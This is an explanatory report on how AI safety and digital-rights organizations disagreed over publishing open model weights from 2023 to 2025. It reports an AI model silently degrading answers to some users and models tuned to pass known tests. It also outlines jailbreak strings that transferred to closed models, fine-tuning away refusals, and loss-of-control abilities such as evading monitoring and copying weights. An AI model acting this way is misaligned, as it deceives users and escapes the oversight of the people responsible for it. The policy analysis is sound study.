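# How AI safety organizations disagreed over open-weight models, 2023–2025

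## Open weights and the organizations that disagreed about them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Between 2023 and 2025, governments in the United States and Europe considered whether developers should remain free to publish the weights of their most powerful models. Organizations that all cited serious risks from AI gave them conflicting advice. Some wanted restrictions on the most capable models, some saw publication itself as a protection against those risks, and others wanted governments to test first and impose restrictions only if there was evidence of added danger.

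### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers train the model on a very large body of examples, which for a large language model means trillions of fragments of text, and adjust the weights until the output serves the objective they have chosen. Training is the expensive part, and it produces a set of files that anyone who holds them can copy.

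Many developers keep their models' weights private. Users reach such a closed model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes what a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

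The most important change is that other people can now alter the model. They can fine-tune it by continuing its training on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Without any new data, they can also merge it with other models or shrink it by removing some of its numbers or storing them less precisely. All this takes much less money, computing power and skill than training a model from nothing, and NTIA expected the difference to grow. But people can just as easily train away a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests and then pass the altered version on. Closed models have this weakness too, since users find prompts that get around the safeguards ("jailbreaks") and some developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs. The developer of a closed model can respond, however, for example by screening what users send or by mixing safety examples into their fine-tuning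 data. NTIA found that these measures do not work reliably once other people have the weights.

Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites research in which well-meaning users did so by fine-tuning a model on harmless-looking material, often without standard evaluations detecting the change. Much of the policy argument therefore depends on the technical question of tamper resistance, or how well safeguards survive modification by someone who holds the weights.

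A developer who publishes weights also can no longer monitor the model's users or withdraw the model. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a file, but people who have already downloaded it can share it elsewhere. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users put Meta's models to military uses that the licence forbade. However, large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests are more likely to work than against a small model on somebody's laptop.

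Finally, users can run the model on machines they choose, so a hospital or a bank can use it without sending confidential records to the developer. For the same reason, the developer won't notice if a user is working on malware.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, traces both the main benefits and the main risks of open models to the fact that anyone can access, inspect and alter the weights. The organizations mostly agree on this, but they differ over how to weigh the benefits against the risks.

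### Between open and closed

People often call any model with downloadable weights “open source”, which overstates what its developer has released. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published the first version of its definition of open-source AI on 28 October 2024, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). Everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but may keep the data itself private. Llama does not meet this definition, as The Decoder reported, although Meta promotes itself as a champion of open AI.

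The distinction between open-source and open-weight models matters in law, where an exemption for "open-source" models may cover fewer models than its supporters assume. It matters less for danger, because someone who has only the weights can still repurpose the model. They cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it, however, which is why Özcan and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight."

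Developers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. With structured access, a developer gives chosen users controlled use of a model without publishing its weights; vetted researchers, for example, might examine the weights while the public cannot. With staged release, the developer widens access in steps and publishes the weights last, only if the earlier steps have shown no serious harm. The pauses between steps give researchers time to find problems. NTIA cites an estimate that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Both arrangements let the developer stop, which it can no longer do once the weights are online.

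The value of that option depends on what other developers have already released. This is why marginal risk matters, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. The option's value also depends on the capability gap, which is the time between a closed model first showing a capability and an open-weight model matching it. NTIA calls this gap the "policymaking runway", viewing it as the time governments have to act.

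Most open-weight models are too weak to matter in this debate. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times the size of others. NTIA's report covers only "dual-use foundation models", a legal category for broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. NTIA conceded that the size threshold is awkward, because many capable open models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and better training methods keep making small models stronger.

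### Which organizations are safety-aligned

Here, an organization is safety-aligned if it says that reducing serious risks from AI is a main reason for its work, whatever policies it supports. A definition that also depended on policies would settle in advance which view of open weights counts as the safe one.

The clearest cases are groups that concentrate on catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, described itself as “dedicated to mitigating the catastrophic risks of AI”. In its strategy statement, it named its main worries as biological weapons, “intelligence explosions” (AI systems improving AI at a runaway pace) and the gradual disempowerment of humanity. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which dates from 2014, also works on nuclear war and other dangers, but FLI's *Our mission* puts steering technology “away from extreme large-scale risks” at the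 centre and lists advanced AI among its present priorities. PauseAI, a network of volunteers around a non-profit organization, aims to mitigate the risks of AI, including human extinction, by persuading governments to halt the development of superhuman systems, according to its *FAQ*.

These groups are stricter than most, but none of them set out to ban open models as such. The Center for AI Policy asked for narrow laws on the most advanced general-purpose systems and chips, and PauseAI expects almost all existing AI to remain legal under its plan. The version of that plan in PauseAI (2024) does not mention open weights, but it would allow deployment only with an international agency's approval, and only for models without dangerous capabilities. A developer would presumably need the same approval to publish the weights of a powerful model.

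EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online group that wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, and it became a non-profit research institute in 2023. It calls the technology "both highly promising and potentially dangerous" and objects to leaving decisions about it to the employees of a handful of companies. Its three lines of work are open infrastructure, general science and safety, which includes safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper on the group's development, claims that the group has focused on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) and other AI risks "since its inception". EleutherAI therefore counts as an AI safety organization in this report, though reducing risk is not its only purpose.

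Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group in Washington, are harder to classify. Mozilla's *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* addresses the root causes of “today's AI harms” rather than the catastrophes that concern FLI. In March 2024 the two organizations sent the US commerce secretary a letter with nearly 50 signatories, and Mozilla (2024) summarized its case that open models help innovation, competition, research, and civil and human rights, as well as safety and security. The full text, available as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter*, urges the administration to consult the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science as well as national security. CDT (2024) sent NTIA its own comments on 27 March.

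Mozilla and CDT count as AI safety organizations if serious risks include discrimination, surveillance and corporate dominance. Under a narrower definition that covers only mass casualties or loss of human control, part of the disagreement about open weights becomes one between safety groups and digital-rights groups. The narrower definition has critics. When FLI called for a pause on large AI experiments in 2023, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell objected that “ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have” (quoted in Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*). The broader definition seems preferable here because Mozilla and CDT made their arguments about open weights in the same consultations as the other groups and responded to the same fears, although safety is only one of their aims.

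### Commercial interests

Anthropic and OpenAI also took part in these disputes. Both publish safety policies for their models and sell access to closed ones. CSET notes that users may choose open models instead of paying for closed ones, which would reduce closed developers' revenue. Restrictions on open weights could therefore protect the two companies' income, whatever their motives for supporting any particular rule. OpenAI's position became more complicated in August 2025, when it released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss.

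Mozilla made the accusation outright in 2024, though without naming either company. It saw “a clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight” behind the closed developers' talk of misuse. PauseAI rejects a related suspicion, that AI companies promote the fear of extinction to manipulate the public. It replies that scientists, activists and charities had raised the alarm since the early 2000s, that the companies mostly took it up only in 2023, and that businesses normally play down the dangers of their products. This is a fair answer to the claim that the companies invented the risk, but it doesn't address the claim that they stand to gain from rules that bind their open competitors. The Center for AI Policy said that it took no money from companies that build AI software or hardware, so strict rules do have advocates outside the industry.

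Some supporters of openness also have a commercial interest in it. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which calls openness "an antidote, not a poison", has more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories include people from EleutherAI and CDT, but also Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mozilla announced its own startup for open-source AI, Mozilla.ai, in Fortune (2023). It was candid about its commercial interest in *The AI Act and Foundation Models*, a paper for the negotiations on the EU's AI law, where it asked for lighter duties for small community projects and added that it did not mean to exempt its own commercial activities.

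### Three worries that point to different policies

Money explains only part of the disagreement, because organizations without a product to sell also disagreed. They were worried about different things.

Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It is the most direct argument for keeping weights private, because publishing them weakens the safeguards and ends the monitoring. Someone who mainly fears misuse may still favour publication if the marginal risk is small, or if defenders gain more from an open model than attackers do.

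The implications of open weights are less obvious for loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and cannot be stopped or corrected. A developer can shut down a closed model for every customer, but nobody can shut down every copy of an open one. But EleutherAI holds that independent researchers must be able to study increasingly powerful systems, and much research into how a model works internally requires its weights. PauseAI sees the danger as starting earlier, during training. It wants governments to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to make them safe, which would postpone the question of whether to publish their weights.

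Power concentration is the risk that a few companies, governments or people gain lasting dominance through control of AI. EleutherAI considers this a reason to keep models open, and the *Joint Statement* likewise warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) raises the same concern but does not mention open weights. It opposes near-monopolies and government surveillance as firmly as it opposes AI-enabled weapons and uncontrolled superintelligence. It proposes licensing, liability, competitive markets, democratic decisions, a pause on frontier experiments and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence.

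An organization's main concern does not reliably predict what it recommends on open weights. CSET observed that when evidence is uncertain, people lean on the benefits or risks tied to what they already care about most, and that people with the same priority can still reach opposite conclusions. Positions can also vary with the time horizon, since someone can consistently support releasing the weights of today's models and oppose releasing those of models built a few years from now.

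The organizations disagreed publicly in six disputes. NTIA's consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), ran from 26 February to 27 March 2024, and the resulting report came out on 30 July, according to the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). On 14 March 2025, Van Beek's *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* (2025) set out FLI's advice to the White House on the US AI Action Plan.

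| Dispute | Dates | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and California's SB 1047 | 2023 to September 2024 | Should developers of very large models, open ones included, have legal safety duties? |
| EU AI Act | 2023 to 2025 | How far should open-source models be exempt? |
| NTIA consultation | February to July 2024 | Should the US government restrict the publication of weights? |
| DeepSeek | From January 2025 | How should governments respond to capable Chinese open-weight models? |
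| US AI Action Plan | March to July 2025 | Should federal policy promote open models? |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | August 2025 | Can a developer show before release that publishing weights is safe enough? |

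## The case for restricting the most capable open models

Two papers contain most of the argument for keeping some weights private. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) asked how governments should oversee models that could threaten public safety. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied the same concern to the publication of weights. Both lead authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Anderljung's co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Neither paper states any employer's policy, and both carry a notice that not every author endorses every claim.

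Supporters of restriction argued that some future models would give serious help to attackers or prove hard to control. Once the weights were public, the developer's safeguards would no longer hold and nobody could take the model back. In at least some fields, defenders would need more time to protect society than attackers would need to do damage. They concluded that developers should not publish the weights of models above some threshold of danger, at least until defences improved.

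Seger and colleagues argued that for some highly capable models likely to appear in the near future, the risks of publishing the weights may outweigh the benefits, and that in that case developers should keep them private "at least initially". By "highly capable" they meant models that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They thought that open release had done more good than harm so far, and in a footnote they said they were not claiming that any existing model was too risky to release.

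### Capabilities that developers cannot predict

Both groups worried about capabilities such as helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and evading human control. Neither group thought the models of 2023 threatened catastrophe, and the signs they cited were early ones. After biosecurity experts tested its Claude model, Anthropic had reported that the model probably gave would-be attackers only a little help, but that this help could become serious within two to three years. Another research team had asked a drug-discovery system for highly toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. That system was a narrow tool of the kind Anderljung and colleagues left out of their proposals, so it is weak evidence about the general-purpose models they wanted to regulate.

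Anderljung and colleagues defended restricting models for abilities that nobody has yet seen in them. They argued that abilities sometimes jump as models grow, although they acknowledged a dispute about whether these jumps are real. Users also keep finding new abilities after release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its performance considerably. A developer who waits for proof of danger may therefore not find it until the model is public.

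In its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepted that current systems probably posed no catastrophic risk, but argued that no reliable method exists for determining a system's capabilities before training or for ruling out unexpected ones afterwards. If MIRI is right, it is hard to see what test could clear a powerful model for release. Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, proposed that a model with no known dangers but a lot of uncertainty might count as safe after, say, 12 months of monitoring.

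In 2023 the danger was a prediction, and people still disagree about which models it applies to. In a 2026 commentary, the law firm Mishcon de Reya said it was reasonable to worry that releasing a model can't be undone, but it considered the public evidence incomplete on whether current models were dangerous enough to justify that worry.

### Safeguards after release

Some safeguards take almost no effort to remove. Seger and colleagues point out that users could disable the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Making a model more dangerous takes more work, because it requires a suitable dataset, computing power and some expertise. But people who only want to use a model don't have to pay to build it. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million in computing, while anyone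 could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour.

People also get around the safeguards on closed models, but open models can help them do it. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests, and the method also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues cite this as a drawback of openness, but it also shows that keeping the weights private had not made those three models secure. Their developers could still change them after learning of the attack, whereas the developer of an open model can't change copies that others have already downloaded.

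Developers could also keep a dangerous capability out of a model by filtering its training data, which Seger and colleagues think is often better than relying on safeguards that users can remove. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, later did this for inappropriate content. If the method worked for biology or hacking, developers could publish more models without contradicting the rest of the case for restriction.

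### Why irreversibility matters

Much of the case for restriction depends on the fact that developers cannot withdraw model weights once they have published them, whereas they can still publish weights they have withheld. This favours waiting whenever the danger is uncertain and later evidence might settle the question. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to security researchers keeping a software flaw quiet until the company has released a fix. They suggest that it may be prudent to hold back potentially dangerous capabilities in the same way "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible".

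Safety updates don't solve the problem, because some users won't want to install them. A software patch usually benefits the person who installs it, but a safety update often removes something the model could do. Attackers have good reason to keep the old version, and so does someone who wants an image generator to produce nude art, an example from Seger and colleagues.

However, a developer that withholds a model's weights can choose whether to release them only while they stay private. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week other people had posted them online. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation should also cover security during development, since a thief can take a model before its developer deploys it. They also wrote that, even without a leak, other developers commonly matched or improved on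 new results within one or two years. If so, keeping one model's weights private may only delay the spread of its capabilities by that long, unless the rules also bind other developers.

Restriction might also do irreversible damage. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, argues that people who mean harm could train their own models or obtain existing ones through theft, bribery or blackmail, while everyone else went without. Those with the best models might then become more powerful than any state. Such a concentration of power could be as hard to reverse as a release, so irreversibility alone is not enough to justify restriction. Seger and colleagues reply that publishing weights does little to spread the computing power, data and talent needed to build leading models. They would rather share control through regulation, citizens' assemblies and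 oversight boards that represent the public.

### Attack and defence

Openness has generally made software safer. When anyone can read the code, more people find and fix flaws, and defenders tend to gain more than attackers. This is probably the best reason to doubt the case for restriction. Seger and colleagues examine this objection using questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe: whether attackers or defenders could have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can understand and apply it, how many more people will work on defences once it is public, whether good fixes exist, and how easily those fixes reach everyone who needs them.

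Publishing a flaw in ordinary software is relatively safe because attackers would often have found it themselves, a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. With AI models, publication can teach attackers things they would not easily have discovered otherwise. Developers do not understand advanced models well enough to trace every failure to its source, and their fixes tend to be partial. Some defences also require changes in society, which developers cannot ship as an update.

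Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded from this that openness will probably favour attackers more as models become more capable. Seger and colleagues kept the conclusion tentative because the balance between attack and defence varies across models and uses. Anderljung and colleagues allowed that AI might eventually help cyberdefence more than cyberattack, if defenders find and patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. The case for restriction requires attackers to have the advantage in only one field, if the consequences there would be catastrophic, but someone still has to show which field it is and that a particular model makes the difference.

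### Where to draw the line

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators might start with models trained using more than about 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), perhaps more than any developer had used by mid-2023. They treated computing power only as a first filter. Their concern was capability, and like supporters of open weights they judged its danger by marginal risk. They considered licences appropriate only for the highest-risk activities, and thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive.

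Seger and colleagues proposed no numerical threshold, but wanted developers to assess each model before release, including what it might do after fine-tuning. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licences or fines where the stakes were high enough. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy likewise asked the government to stop the weights of "high-risk" models from becoming widely available.

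Other proposals would apply earlier, during training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states prohibit models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, regulate developers above a lower limit, and ban human-level AI altogether. PauseAI proposes an international agency that would approve deployments, as well as new training runs above a certain size, such as one billion parameters.

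Neither these proposals nor the Future of Life Institute's wider programme of licensing and pauses would have banned all open-weight models, but some rules would have reached well beyond the most advanced systems. An essay in Ben's Bites (2024) accuses many safety organizations and individuals of advocating bans that would have criminalized publishing models already available in January 2024. This does not fit Anderljung or Seger, who both said that existing models had not reached the danger they described. It is closer to the position of PauseAI, whose proposed limit of one billion parameters would put most new language models, open or closed, under an approval system. Even Vicuna-7B, small by 2023 standards, has about seven billion. The system would require a licence to train rather than ban publishing, but for a volunteer project without the means to obtain approval, the effect might be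 the same.

Fixed limits also become outdated. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that exemptions for smaller models create a "regulatory cliff". Once open models outgrow the exemption, as they have in the EU, their developers could face liability of unknown extent with no clear way to comply. The same limit can also become too lenient, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing power. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later, because both chips and algorithms had improved. Regulators would have to keep revising the limit, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was not precise enough for a law.

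*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) proposes that governments regulate deployment, meaning the products and services that people build on a model, and leave release alone. It points out that the largest companies mostly sell access to their models and rarely publish the weights, so a law against release would spare them and burden their open competitors. This is a serious point about competition, but regulating deployment would do little to prevent misuse, because the criminals and hostile governments who most concerned Anderljung and colleagues would ignore the rules.

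### Misuse and loss of control

People who worry about misuse object to open weights because of who might download them. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, a model that gives them real help, and safeguards they can remove. A closed model can resolve this worry if its developer screens users and blocks dangerous requests. Better defences outside the model also help. Anderljung and colleagues mention that companies that make DNA to order should check for dangerous sequences.

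A well-meaning user could lose control of a model, which might then act against their wishes on a machine that nobody else is watching. Seger and colleagues list abilities that would make this dangerous, such as evading monitoring, acquiring money and computing power, and copying the model's own weights out of the developer's systems, but they call these more speculative than misuse. An open-weight model would not need that last ability, since its weights are already public. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* describes conversations with researchers in August 2024, when nearly all research on controlling AI seemed to focus on models running inside leading laboratories. Precautions that depend on a laboratory's staff and equipment do not work for a model running elsewhere.

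Concerns about misuse and loss of control therefore both support restricting the release of powerful models' weights, but they have different implications for closed models. If the danger is that developers cannot control their own systems, keeping the weights private does not guarantee safety, and the natural remedies are development licences, limits on computing power or a pause. These restrictions would apply to all developers, including those releasing open weights. PauseAI lists both loss of control and misuse among the dangers that call for preparation.

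### Alternatives to publication

Restricting weights also restricts research that uses them. Seger and colleagues proposed several substitutes, including vetted downloads for trusted researchers, outside audits, and research APIs that allow more fine-tuning than ordinary customer access. They also recommended staged release. A developer that has to keep adding safeguards at each stage learns that publishing the model would probably lead to misuse, because users could remove those safeguards.

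Another suggestion was to pay members of the public to report safety failures. An early trial by OpenAI offered only $20,000 in API credits as prizes and attracted more than 1,500 submissions, but OpenAI said the submissions revealed few problems its own testers had not already found.

These arrangements let the developer control access, and it might favour researchers who support its commercial interests. Outsiders may also not know enough about a private model to ask for the access they need. Seger and colleagues suggested that an independent body could decide who gets access and how much. Their overall advice was to "make open-source decisions with care", and they thought government intervention necessary even though they acknowledged that companies might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

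## The case for open weights made from concern about AI risk

EleutherAI's founders thought AI safety might be the most important problem anyone could work on, and they saw this as a reason to publish weights. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* explains why the group planned to release a model like GPT-3. Some safety research requires a large trained model, which few researchers could afford to build. GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size did not threaten the world. The group wanted outsiders to study these models before far more dangerous ones arrived.

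The group also thought that withholding weights would achieve little. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could build a similar model by scaling up a known design. It expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to do more than 99% of the harm, and thought that nobody could keep the technology from them. Both figures are guesses. The reasoning applies better to a government running a propaganda campaign than to the case that worried Seger and Anderljung, in which a model helps a non-expert make a weapon.

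However, EleutherAI would not release a model of, say, one quadrillion parameters (GPT-3 had 175 billion), because nobody could know what such a system might do. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, later started Conjecture, a company that does not publish its models by default.

In 2023 other writers also argued that many independent people find more faults than one company does, that defenders need AI they control, and that closed development puts a dangerous technology in too few hands.

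### Research that needs the weights

Someone who can only send prompts to a model can observe what it does but has little evidence of why. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. With white-box access, a researcher can also read the model's weights and activations (the values it computes while producing an answer) and fine-tune the model.

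Interpretability research, which tries to identify the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, depends on access to the model's weights. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, EleutherAI's executive director, Biderman, mentioned work on measuring models' "internal beliefs". Such measurements could, in principle, reveal when a model's answers differ from what it internally represents as true.

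White-box access also makes it easier to look for weaknesses. Researchers can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and so search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Such a search on open models produced the jailbreak strings that also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Fine-tuning can also reveal harmful capabilities that prompts may miss because they stay dormant until somebody trains the model a little further.

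Other research needs more than the finished weights. EleutherAI released its Pythia models (2023) with copies of the weights saved at successive points in training and a record of the order in which the models saw their data. Researchers can use these to find out when an ability or a flaw appeared and what data the model had been trained on by then. Biderman's examples mostly require the training data: whether a model has copied an author's work, what makes it repeat long passages, and whether it has inferred a fact or memorized it. Someone who downloads a Llama model can do interpretability research and fine-tuning but cannot answer these questions, because Meta has not published the data. This part of the argument supports open-source AI in the strict sense, a standard that most open-weight releases do not meet.

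Auditors can do much useful testing without a model's weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and describes AI systems as well suited to it, since auditors can query them repeatedly and see how they would behave in practice. But Casper and colleagues had already pointed out that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

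### Access without publication

Seger and colleagues had proposed giving vetted researchers access to models while keeping the weights private. Casper and colleagues developed a version of this called "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers could run any process on a model indirectly, without being able to copy its weights. This would allow every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning experiment that their paper compares. Developers could protect the weights with specially designed APIs, secure research sites and legal agreements. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) also notes that researchers can study a base model through an API without receiving its weights.

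If these arrangements worked as designed, little safety research would require published weights. In January 2024, however, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model in which the auditors had more than black-box access and limited documentation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found that the access existing APIs provided was not deep or flexible enough for much outside research.

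*After the Award* (2026) examined ten access programmes, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic, a University of Toronto award of credits for Claude's API and a Stanford grant of Google Cloud credits. API credits pay for more queries, but they do not in themselves let anyone look inside the model.

The developer also usually decides who gets access. Biderman complained that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits. She also described Baldur, a model for formal mathematical reasoning that Google built with several academics. Google never made it available outside the company, and the academics lost access when the project ended. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), which favours structured access for academics, asks how to stop such programmes from entrenching inequalities between institutions.

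Even a fair selection committee might choose badly. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that selecting researchers by priority fields may exclude contributions nobody foresaw. A committee in 2020, for example, would have had little reason to admit EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who had met online. Developers also often retire older models, which makes it hard for others to repeat an experiment. A published model remains available because others can keep copies that its developer cannot recall.

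Most of these complaints concern how developers manage access, and better institutions could address them. Seger and colleagues had already suggested that an independent body might choose which researchers get access. Losing contributors nobody foresaw is harder to fix, because any vetting system has to turn some people away.

Publishing weights has limits as a research policy. Releasing one company's weights does not let anyone inspect another company's model, so researchers who work on open models have to hope their findings apply to models they cannot inspect. The jailbreak strings did work on other models, but EleutherAI itself noted that some abilities appear only in larger models. A new release also adds less research value, and less risk, when similar models are already public.

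The research argument is therefore convincing for models that pose little danger, since publishing their weights lets everyone study them. It is much weaker for the first model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Secure access could preserve most of the research on such a model, and the developer could still withdraw that access if something went wrong. But somebody would first have to build it and make it independent of the developer.

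### More people looking for faults

The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla published in October 2023, bases its case mainly on the value of outside scrutiny. It appeared in the same week as President Biden's executive order on AI and the UK's AI Safety Summit. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same of proprietary technology, and claimed that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could prevent society-wide harm.

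The signatories included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, and ministers from France and Taiwan. They acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, and endorsed a "spectrum of approaches" from open source to open science. Signing therefore did not commit anyone to publishing the weights of every future model. The short statement supports its claim about scrutiny only with an appeal to experience.

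Biderman argued that the safety filters on popular commercial models were much better at making the models look safe than at making them safe, and that closed models' dangers were "just hidden". She also noted that different papers sometimes report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. She proposed publishing the evaluation code, training data and experimental setup, though a company could publish its evaluation code while keeping its weights private. MLCommons, an industry consortium, told NTIA that open weights also help people develop safety benchmarks.

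Users can keep the old version of an open model even after someone finds a flaw in it. Scrutiny therefore helps most when the flaw is a bias or error that users want fixed.

### Tools that defenders control

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, critically reviewed Anderljung and colleagues' proposals in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023. He argued that most people would use powerful AI to create and protect, and that society would be safer if experts in computer security and biological weapons could all work with the best models and share their results. In his view, licensing would give full access to a handful of people at a few companies, and everyone else would depend on them for protection.

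He also proposed defending the places where an AI-assisted attack would have to happen. If AI can find vulnerable infrastructure, he reasoned, defenders can use it to find the same weak points first. Securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than controlling all the world's computers. His proposal assumes that defenders can fix a weakness in time once they know about it, which Seger and colleagues doubted.

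Defenders can already use closed models, but only on the provider's terms. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* gives an example from June 2026, when an Anthropic policy allowed the company's product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. A hospital or a security team running its own copy of an open model would not risk having a provider silently degrade its answers, although it might have to accept a less capable model.

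The best-known essay on defence from this period supports open weights less than its reputation suggests. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin thought that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. He proposed "d/acc", the idea of speeding up technologies that make people harder to attack, such as faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure phones. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. Developers could build all of his examples without anyone publishing the weights of a leading AI model.

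Buterin asked whether to ban research on extremely advanced AI and require developers to make the permitted systems open source. He thought this might reduce the profit motive and give people more equal access. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) discussed legal liability and a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware. A reader could accept his whole programme and still oppose publishing the weights of the most powerful models.

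### Concentrated power as a danger

Howard's main argument starts from the same fear as the case for restriction. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so a regulator who requires that guarantee must limit the public to a narrow service such as a chatbot. People with access to the full model can still fine-tune it, study it and use it to build better ones, so their advantage over the public grows.

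Howard then argued that licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI progress stalls, but that if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing would leave a few groups in control of it. His case against restriction therefore grows stronger as AI becomes more powerful. A few weeks earlier, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had likewise argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

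This argument assumes that a few people could use closed AI to dominate everyone else, that publishing weights would prevent this, and that society could survive broad access. If one person with a powerful model could start a pandemic, everyone else's good intentions would not prevent it. Howard felt less urgency than his opponents, partly because he expected progress to be slow. He cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043.

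Buterin objected to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He reported nine informal online polls in which most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by any company, government or international body. But he doubted that many competing AIs would stay in balance. In Ethereum, the share of the network running the most popular software fell from over 70% to under 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. He feared that if AI systems could improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead too fast for anyone to restore the balance.

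### The case in 2026

Two essays from the summer of 2026 restated the concern about power but did not ask developers to publish everything. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, published in June, Asawa and Gonzalez accepted that nobody can enforce safeguards on open weights after a broad release. They also doubted that private markets would pay for many open models at the frontier. But they thought existing access for outside researchers could not be impartial while AI companies chose who took part, what they studied and when their access ended.

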